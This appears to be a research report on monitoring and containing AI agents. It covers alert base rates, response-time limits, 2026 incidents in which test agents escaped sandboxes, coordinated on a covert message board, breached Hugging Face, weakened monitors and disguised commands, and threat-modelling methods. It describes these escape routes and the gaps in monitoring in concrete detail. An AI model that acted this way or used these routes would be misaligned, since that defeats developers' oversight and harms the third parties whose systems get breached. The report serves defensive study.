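Suppose a developer's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it raises an alert on 90 of the harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The team receives 10,089 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are for harmful runs, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of all runs correctly.

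Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates:

P(harmful | alert) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. With p = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the chance that an alert is real is 0.89%. In a million runs, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, it could raise only 90 false alerts across the 999,900 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Raising the detection rate to 100% instead would barely help, because only 100 of 10,099 alerts would be real, which is still under 1%.

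Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, whereas raising its false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the share to about 2%, even if it still caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detection.

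Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson based the estimate on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships.

The result also depends on whether the monitor judges single actions or whole runs. Suppose it checks each action separately, a run has 1,000 actions, and the false-positive rate is 0.01% per action. If the errors are independent, the monitor flags about 10% of harmless runs (1 − 0.9999^1000). Checking each action also gives the monitor more chances to catch a harmful run. Axelsson acknowledged that counting each attack as a single event may not suit anomaly detection.

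Harmful runs may be much more common in hacking tests. The UK's AISI found unauthorised attacks in 10 of the 122 runs it examined after its July incident. Across those runs, a monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate would raise about nine true alerts and one false one. But that false-positive rate is hard to achieve when the permitted work itself consists of attacks. If the monitor flagged half the harmless runs, it would raise 56 false alerts alongside the same nine true ones.

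### False alerts in practice

Tjhai and colleagues reported in 2008 that 96% of Snort's alerts were false when it monitored a university's web server. Sommestad and Franke (2015) put the figure above 98% for a security exercise, and Cotroneo and colleagues (2019) refer to analyses in which it was 99%. One server and one exercise don't show what is typical. These figures are shares of alerts, not false-positive rates, which can be much lower. In the example of the million runs, 99% of alerts are false although the monitor flags only 1% of harmless runs.

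Many false alerts are "benign triggers", in which a tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule might report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old program needs it. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of many false positives but attributed most of them to benign triggers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed alerts from a working security operations centre and also attributed most of them to benign triggers.

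A more accurate rule would not remove such alerts, because the rule already identifies what happened correctly. Somebody has to add information about the environment, such as which machines need the old software or which agents have instructions to scan ports. This work may grow as companies use more agents. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, which monitors customers' computers for intruders, reports that AI agents triggered leads, or signs that something may need investigation, at 2.5 times the rate people did. The company does not give the share of these leads that turned out to be harmful.

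The people who sort alerts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alerts from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alert showed a security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, but the lack of correct justifications is a concern for containment, because a colleague can't easily check a decision to ignore an alert if nobody can explain it.

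### Wider monitors and second checks

To catch unfamiliar attacks, designers usually have to accept weaker evidence, which harmless activity also produces. Suppose the developer loosens the monitor so that its detection rate rises from 90% to 99% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. It now catches nine more harmful runs but raises 19,998 more false alerts, or 2,222 for each additional harmful run caught. In the Swedish tests of Snort, switching on every rule also increased both detection and false alarms.

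A monitor can sometimes cover more attacks without raising more false alarms. An allowlist on the package store, for example, should raise few false alarms because the store rarely needs a new address. False alarms are harder to avoid when the monitor has to judge a broad category such as deception.

A second, slower check can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose a more careful monitor rechecks the 10,089 flagged runs, confirms 90% of the real alerts and rejects 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 45% are real. The developer runs the slower check on only about 1% of runs. But the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%, because the second check misses some harmful runs that the first one caught.

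A person who is right 83% of the time would be a much weaker filter. If that accuracy applied equally to real and false alerts, about 75 real alerts and 1,700 false ones would remain, so only 4% of the remaining alerts would be real. Spending half an hour on each of the 10,089 alerts would also take one person about two and a half working years.

CrowdStrike filters in stages on a far larger scale. It analyses 7 trillion events a day, which yield more than 14 million leads, but it sends customers only about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly 100 a day. So staged filtering can reduce that volume to something people can read, though the figures don't measure how many intrusions the filters discarded.

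A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both are language models that flag port scans as suspicious, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If the first check misses an attack because the agent gave an innocent explanation for it, no alert reaches the second.

Alerts can be worth acting on even when most are false. In the million runs, an alert raises the chance that a run is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. Pausing every flagged run therefore means about 111 unnecessary pauses for each necessary one. This is worthwhile if a typical harmful run does more than 111 times as much damage as an unnecessary pause, assuming that the pause comes in time. Pausing a test usually does much less damage than disconnecting a hospital's or a bank's servers, so an AI developer can justify acting on weaker alerts than most companies can.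 *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for ordinary computer systems, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

### The time to harm

Monitoring-based containment works only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

The first term is the time from the start of the attack to the alert, the second is the time from the alert to the decision to stop the agent, and the third is the time from that decision until the agent can no longer act. Their sum must be less than the time from the start of the attack to the harm. If the monitor takes 2 minutes, staff take 20 and the shutdown takes 5, the agent can act for 27 minutes. This response is fast enough to prevent a theft that takes an hour to prepare, but not one that takes 4 minutes.

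Designers can gain time to respond by watching for an earlier step in an attack. On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers about three minutes after uploading the file that exposed those secrets. An alert on the upload would have left about three minutes to respond, while an alert on the agents' first contact with the internet, on 8 July, would have left more than three days. But early steps are often ambiguous, so an alert on every unusual connection would probably cause more false alarms than an alert on stolen secrets.

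The shutdown can also take longer than expected. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and stopped the hacking test that had led to it. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had found still running.

### How long intruders stay hidden and how fast they move

Figures from ordinary break-ins suggest that detecting an intruder often takes far longer than carrying out an attack. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, conducted in 2025. The median dwell time, the period from intrusion to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted an average of 393 days. Many organisations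 delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they detect such an intrusion they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

Victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. Outside organisations told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%. These figures cover only break-ins that Mandiant investigated, and companies have less reason to call Mandiant about attacks that their monitors stopped at once, so the figures probably understate how well monitoring works.

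Intruders can do a lot in much less than 14 days. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first machine they entered to others on the network. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one case, the intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike sells fast detection, but even if the true average were twice as long, a team that reads its alerts once a day would be too late.

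Mandiant found a similar change in how criminals cooperate. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand access to another group, which may lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start whenever it likes, though it doesn't necessarily do harm within 22 seconds.

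Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat minor alerts as urgent. The advice makes sense given these times, but following it takes a lot of work because minor alerts are usually the most common. Mandiant also recommends combining related alerts and adding information about the environment, which could reduce that work.

Patching can't always make up for slow detection either. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at about minus seven days, meaning attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists.

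### Reviewing afterwards or holding the action

A monitor can review an agent's actions afterwards, or it can hold each action for its approval. Reviewing afterwards doesn't slow the agent down. The monitor can read a long sequence of actions before judging it, and a false alarm takes up someone's time without necessarily interrupting the work. But the agent may do harm before the review ends, so this approach depends on the time condition. It suits harms that develop slowly or that the operator can undo.

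An action held for checking can't do harm while it waits, but holding actions slows the run. If a run has 1,000 actions and each check takes two seconds, the checks add 33 minutes. A longer run is also more likely to include a wrongful refusal. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action and independent errors, about 63% of harmless 1,000-action runs would have at least one. In a test of ability, such refusals could make the model look less capable than it is.

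AISI reported in August that it is difficult to monitor hacking tests as they happen. This is hardest for a monitor that holds actions until it approves them, because it has to decide quickly and every mistake either blocks the test or lets through an attack that the hold was meant to stop.

The two approaches work better together. A developer could let an agent read files and run code inside its sandbox and review a record of those actions afterwards, but hold any attempt to contact a new address or use a new password for approval. Few actions would have to wait, including many that the developer can't undo. OpenAI's auto-review mode similarly checks only commands that need extra permissions. This approach assumes that the developer knows which actions can cause harm outside the sandbox. If an agent used permitted actions to find a channel out that the developer didn't know about, it would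 not have to wait for approval.

### OpenAI's response targets

In August 2026, OpenAI published targets for part of this process. Its chain-of-thought monitors feed a system that should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the run. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

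The second target puts the burden of proof on those who want a run to continue. This is sensible when a pause causes little disruption and the possible harm is large, provided that severe alerts are rare enough for staff to investigate properly. Its effect also depends on what counts as a false alert. The alert of 27 June did not stop a run, even though responders had worked out what the agents were doing and so knew the activity was real. OpenAI is developing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs.

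If staff use all the time allowed, the two steps take an hour, plus however long it takes to detect the activity and shut it down. An hour would have been soon enough in July if the alert had come when the agents first reached the internet. But it is about twice CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes for criminal groups, and agents that already have a working method may need even less time.

These are goals, and OpenAI did not publish how often it meets them. It was still building two tools that could shorten the response. One would let staff find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and the other would end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond quickly.

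## What the AI test incidents of 2026 show

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the agents either carried on or got out again within days. In the other AI test incidents that became public in 2026, the known failures also came mostly from how people configured tests, which runs a monitor covered, or how people responded to alerts. But the public record contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show that unknown classes of attack are rare.

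### Three warnings before the breach

According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file of their own to the package store on 20 April, and the message board began on 12 May. Agents first used the store to reach the internet on 26 May. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed. Some of the agents involved that month were doing ordinary training tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet, and nobody had told them to attack anything.

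The port-sweep alert of 27 June came the day after agents made themselves administrators of the store. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw the message board, but let the run continue. The agents kept control of the store for another week.

The agents then used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. As with the xz backdoor, a side effect revealed activity that nobody was looking for. Responders found an administrator account that no one had authorised and programs that the agents had installed. They took the store offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the message board was, even though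 an internal team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after a rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but the agents were still looking for a way out and exploited a different one. By that afternoon they had started a new message board in a form that a search for the old one could easily have missed.

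The barriers also produced warnings. On 6 July the rebuilt store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls refused another before the agent found a way around them. Refused connections are only weak warnings, because ordinary programs also try to reach forbidden addresses. OpenAI mentions no alert from either event.

### From the breach to the shutdown

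The agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's account lists no alert at the company during those three days. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

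The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a tool flagged unusual calls connected to accounts for the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. One agent completed its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began.

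A faster response could have protected those secrets, which OpenAI says were stolen at 14:43. Under the response targets the company set in August, staff would have had until 13:03 to decide on a pause, leaving an hour and 40 minutes to carry it out before the theft.

OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face itself. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. The agents had taken the first secrets nine days earlier.

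Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. That judgement is fair for the days of the breach, but less fair for the weeks before, when monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July and people decided what to do about them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

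### What Hugging Face's monitoring flagged

Hugging Face detected the attack by combining anomaly detection with a language model. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model reads the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and the company discovered the compromise when its system connected several of those signals. Hugging Face had no description of this attack to match against, and it did not yet know that the attacker had found two ways to run code through the company's dataset software. The case is therefore good evidence that monitors can catch previously unknown attacks.

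The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, but on Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The company later published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). An IT company's summary of that account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on the 13th, after the security team had cut off network access. If the alert came on that Monday, Hugging Face detected the agents about two days after they first took its secrets, and shut them out less than 15 hours after detecting them.

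By then, the agents had done most of their work. noze counts roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July and only 1,130 on the final day. Hugging Face's response may not have been the only reason the attack ended. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and could not explain why. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not always happen before.

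The accounts of the detection don't fully agree. According to noze, a second-hand source, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or combined them. Hugging Face says that combining signals revealed the attack. Both could be true if the signals remained unconnected over the weekend and the system linked them on Monday, but this is a guess.

The agents left the monitoring system a lot of evidence. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their actions failed. Each failed attempt can leave a record, so a more skilful agent that needed fewer attempts would be harder to detect. The agents had also encoded their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered.

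Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it used language models to reconstruct what had happened, which took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. The disclosure doesn't include how long the refusals delayed the investigation, but an investigator who can't read the evidence quickly will take longer to decide what to shut down.

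### New flaws and familiar techniques

The agents found several flaws in the package store that OpenAI and JFrog did not know about, and exploited other new flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software. They also cooperated in a way that was new to OpenAI. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that eventually used it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

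Most of what the agents did with the flaws was familiar. They scanned networks, created administrator accounts and used credentials that people had accidentally published. On 19 July they took control of one of OpenAI's machines by adapting a published exploit for a known flaw in Linux. According to noze, the breach at Hugging Face became much more serious when the agents found a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given full administrator rights across several groups of servers.

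Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps and argues that each matches a technique long listed in MITRE's catalogue. Elastic, which sells security software, claims that its existing rules already watch for these types of behaviour. That is plausible, but matching rules to an attack is much easier after the victim has published a detailed account, and a matching rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on its alert. Hugging Face's tools also produced signals during the attack, if noze is right, but the agents still had about two days.

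OpenAI's internal team saw the message board, the most unusual part of the attack, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and its responders saw it two weeks before. Neither observation led OpenAI to stop the agents from cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A new class of attack can therefore defeat monitoring-based containment even when somebody detects it, because the people alerted may not recognise the danger or know who should respond.

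### Other incidents in 2026

The table compares four other cases. The delay is the time from the start of the activity until somebody noticed it.

| Case | What was new | What revealed it | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI | Little, by Irregular's account, because the isolation was not set up as intended | At Anthropic, an audit after OpenAI's July disclosure | At Anthropic, about three months for the earliest breach | No alert at Anthropic, where the audit found past breaches |
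| AISI's 122 runs of a hacking test, July | An agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer | An alert about unusual outgoing data | Up to three days | The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI investigated |
| OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face, May | No new technique reported | An independent researcher | More than three months | Unclear, but researchers found no evidence of a breach |
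| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | An agent got past a network filter to consult an outside chatbot | OpenAI found it, although the run was reportedly outside its monitoring by mistake | At most five days | OpenAI stopped the run |

Anthropic also reported breaches after OpenAI's disclosure and, according to Axios, Meta disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Without the Hugging Face breach, these incidents might have stayed hidden for longer.

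In the AISI case, monitoring and an attentive person each helped. ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, an opinion piece from the security company Arctic Wolf, calls the maintainer's refusal "the control that held". This is true of the malicious code, but the refusal dealt with only one attempt, and agents took unauthorised action in ten of the runs. The piece also argues that in all three incidents it discusses, a person who noticed in time prevented the worst outcome. The OpenAI case doesn't fit this well, because on 27 June people noticed in time and let the run continue.

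The September case shows how hard it is to achieve complete coverage. In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in every run where a model has access to tools. Less than four weeks later, an agent got out of a run that had reportedly been left unmonitored by mistake. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened monitors meant to watch them.

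Outsiders noticed several of these incidents before the developers did. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Epoch AI noticed Trajectory Labs' agents in October before Trajectory Labs knew what the agents were doing. A victim can treat any attack on its systems as forbidden, whereas a developer has to find the forbidden attacks among thousands that it asked for. But developers can't rely on victims to do their monitoring, because by the time a victim notices an agent, it has already left the sandbox.

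### Configuration, coverage and response

Irregular's tests failed because of their configuration, and the September run apparently escaped monitoring because of a gap in coverage. The Hugging Face case also involved a coverage gap. OpenAI now believes that chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the agents in time, but those monitors had mostly covered coding work. OpenAI's response failed more often than the coverage did. Agents in tests that began on or after 7 July carried out the breach of 11 July, so it could not have happened as it did if OpenAI had ended its hacking tests on 27 June or kept them closed after 5 July.

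That judgement benefits from hindsight. A port scan during a hacking test is usually harmless, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed in the same months. The on-call staff in June may have made a reasonable decision given what they usually saw. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents had taken over the package store, and two days was very little time to find out how and why.

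The design of the test also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that some tasks were impossible by accident, because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit could not produce the required result. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had such a task. A developer could remove broken tasks without knowing what an agent might do when stuck on one.

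The unknown flaws still mattered. In this case, new flaws let the agents out, and a poor response then gave them time to do harm. On 8 July the agents faced a rebuilt store in which OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, and they found another way out almost at once. Configuring the store better against known problems would not have closed that route unless it had removed the store's internet access altogether. Stopping ExploitGym would not have solved the wider problem either, because agents had already reached the internet in May, some of them while doing other work.

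In most of the best-documented failures of 2026, the developer could have acted on information it already had or switched on a control it already intended to use. These incidents therefore give little support to the view that monitoring failed because nobody could have imagined the attack. Ordinary engineering can fix such failures, but a developer that fixes all of them will still have to deal with whatever new attacks remain, and the incidents provide little information about how common those are.

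### Incidents that nobody noticed

The main objection to drawing conclusions from these cases is that an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it. If familiar attacks are easier to notice, the record will make them look more common than they are.

Suppose that 100 incidents take place, and half of them involve an unknown class of attack. If people notice 60% of the familiar attacks and 10% of the unknown ones, the record will contain 30 familiar attacks and 5 unknown ones. Unknown classes would seem to account for one incident in seven, when the true figure is one in two. In general,

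recorded share = b × u / (b × u + a × (1 − u))

where u is the true share of incidents that involve an unknown class, a is the share of familiar incidents that people notice, and b is the share of unknown ones that they notice. If b is zero, the record will contain no unknown classes even if they account for nearly every incident.

The number of cases is also small. If five independent incidents came to light and all used familiar techniques, the true share of incidents from unknown classes could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45), even if people noticed every kind of incident equally often. The real cases provide even less information because several involve the same companies and similar tests, so they aren't independent.

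Outsiders keep finding incidents that developers missed or had not fully disclosed, so the worry about unnoticed incidents is well founded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, traced activity by OpenAI's agents back to 13 May. He found evidence that they had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a stolen credential that day to look for a biology file, but the researchers said the probing went further than its August report described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

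Outside researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of the agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that noticing the May activity could have prevented the July breach. That is possible, but OpenAI noticed other disallowed internet access in May, and the breach still happened.

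As far as anyone has reported, all these late discoveries involved familiar techniques. The incidents still hidden may be different, because researchers who search for resemblances to known incidents will mostly find more of the same kind. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Reuters that the May activity matched known behaviour by OpenAI's agents "to a tee". OpenAI's reviews of its own past runs have a similar bias, because the company improved them specifically to find the types of behaviour that occurred in the Hugging Face incident.

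Victims of attacks as large and noisy as the one on Hugging Face will probably notice stolen data or broken systems eventually. Detection is much less likely when an agent quietly copies a file, passes a message to another agent or deliberately does badly on a test. The record may therefore be a fair guide only to those unknown attacks that cause obvious damage.

Developers could reduce the bias by choosing runs at random, whether or not they raised an alert, and having people examine them closely. If 300 randomly chosen runs contained no escape, the true rate would probably be below 1%, again at 95% confidence. But this works only if the records would show an escape and the reviewers would recognise it. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, with the agents' full reasoning, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that the investigators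 had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing some of the relevant activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one command as another.

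## Threat modelling: listing attacks in advance

Developers can't learn about unnoticed attacks from past incidents, so security engineers also try to list possible attacks before they happen. This practice, called threat modelling, helps them decide which barriers to build and what to monitor. In one study, people using a standard method missed almost two-thirds of the relevant threats in the method's own catalogue. But a threat model can lead to the right safeguard even when it doesn't include the eventual attack.

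### From a diagram to a list of safeguards

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the process through four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack. Analysts ask what they are building, what could go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job.

Threat modellers start by drawing the parts of the system and the data that moves between them. They mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts they trust to different degrees, such as the connection between an agent's virtual computer and the package store. They also name what they want to protect. Then they list threats, rank them by likelihood and harm, and assign a safeguard to each threat serious enough to need one.

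The ranking depends on assumptions about the attacker. An analyst who assumes the attacker is human may dismiss an attack that takes hundreds of tedious steps. After the July breach, OpenAI advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that the attacker's attention is limited.

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, helps analysts list threats by giving them six kinds to look for:

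- Spoofing is pretending to be another user or program.
- Tampering is changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation is being able to deny having done something.
- Information disclosure is obtaining private information.
- Denial of service is making something unavailable to its users.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining access that the system normally withholds.

The analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time. A running program is open to all six kinds of threat. Stored data and data in transit are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and an outside user is open to spoofing and repudiation. For each combination of element and threat type, the analyst consults a catalogue of specific threats and keeps those that apply. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen calculated that diagrams averaging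 about 14 elements would yield an average of 214 threats if someone analysed every element in full.

### Starting from the attacker's goal or from the harm

An attack tree starts from something an attacker wants and branches into the ways of getting it. Suppose the goal is "get the answer to a test without solving it". An agent might find the answer on the internet, steal it from the program that grades the test, or get it from another agent. The internet branch has two steps, reaching the internet and finding the answer there. Blocking either step closes that branch, but the developer has to close every branch to prevent cheating.

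The choice of goal strongly affects which attacks a tree includes. A tree for "reach the internet" might never include other agents, whereas a tree for cheating could naturally include them. OpenAI could have chosen cheating as a goal without hindsight, since it had studied reward hacking for years before the breach. But somebody would still have had to think of the branch about other agents.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from outcomes that the designers consider unacceptable, whether or not anyone wants to cause them. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues developed it to prevent accidents in complex systems, and engineers have since adapted it for security. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For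 each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it isn't given, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that could produce each harmful case.

In a hacking test, one such command is "end the run". An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if staff receive a real alert and don't give that command, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. STRIDE focuses on what an attacker might do, so an analyst using it could easily leave out a poor decision by the people on call.

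Some evidence suggests that thinking about consequences early helps, though it doesn't come from STPA. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that ranks threats at the end. In the industrial case study, participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who ranked threats at the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in productivity, and one case study can't show how widely the result applies.

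### A package store shared by isolated runs

Consider again a package store that agents in many separate runs use to download software. The runs are meant to be isolated from one another, but they all use the same credentials, which allow them to write to the store as well as read from it. Applying STRIDE to the store would raise questions like these:

| Kind of threat | Question about the store | Likely answer |
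|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can one run pass for another? | Yes, because they share credentials |
| Tampering | Can a run change what other runs download? | Possibly, because runs can write to the store |
| Repudiation | Can a run write a file without anyone knowing which run did it? | Yes, unless other records identify the run |
| Information disclosure | Can a run read something it shouldn't? | Yes, if another run has stored something private |
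| Denial of service | Can a run make the store unavailable? | Yes, by sending too many requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a run become an administrator? | Only through a flaw or a configuration error |

OpenAI's agents later tampered with their store's contents, made it unavailable and became its administrators, so several of these questions would have been worth asking. But this is weak evidence for the method, because the categories are so broad that almost any attack fits one of them in hindsight.

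None of the questions directly covers the possibility that two agents might leave messages for each other. Information disclosure comes closest, but STRIDE defines it as someone obtaining private information, and a note left for any agent to find isn't private. The sender and the reader both want the exchange, so neither is a victim. An analyst would treat the exchange as a threat only if the team had named isolation between runs as something to protect. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address risks including uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into which model did what. It doesn't name communication between runs, although the list may be incomplete.

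STRIDE therefore probably wouldn't have led an analyst to imagine a message board, but it could still have led to safeguards against one. An analyst worried about tampering might have made the store read-only for agents, which would have removed the easiest way to leave a note. An analyst worried about repudiation would have given each run its own credentials. This would have shown which runs were writing notes, though it wouldn't have prevented them from doing so.

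Before May, an analyst would have had to guess that an agent working alone would infer that other agents existed, ask them for help and get a reply. OpenAI had one clue, because it trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It now believes that the unofficial messaging grew out of that training. Its later reviews found that agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems as a memory aid or to test something, and that other agents found these notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI looked for this pattern only after the breach.

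The wording of a threat also affects which attacks it covers. "Agents leave notes in files" would have been too narrow, because the agents later put their messages in folder names. "One run can write something that another run can read" covers both forms, and the analyst doesn't have to guess why an agent would do it. An analyst using STPA could reach that wording by starting from the loss "a result that the agent didn't achieve alone". But if the only loss on the list is "an agent reaches the internet", STPA may miss the notes as well.

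### How many threats people miss

Scandariato and colleagues measured how thoroughly people apply STRIDE in a three-year study of 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation and STRIDE's catalogue of threats. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then counted how many of those threats each team had found.

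On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, overlooked 38.7 and reported 4.9 incorrect ones. Teams found 36% of the applicable threats on average. The best team found 53 and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls, and found 31%.

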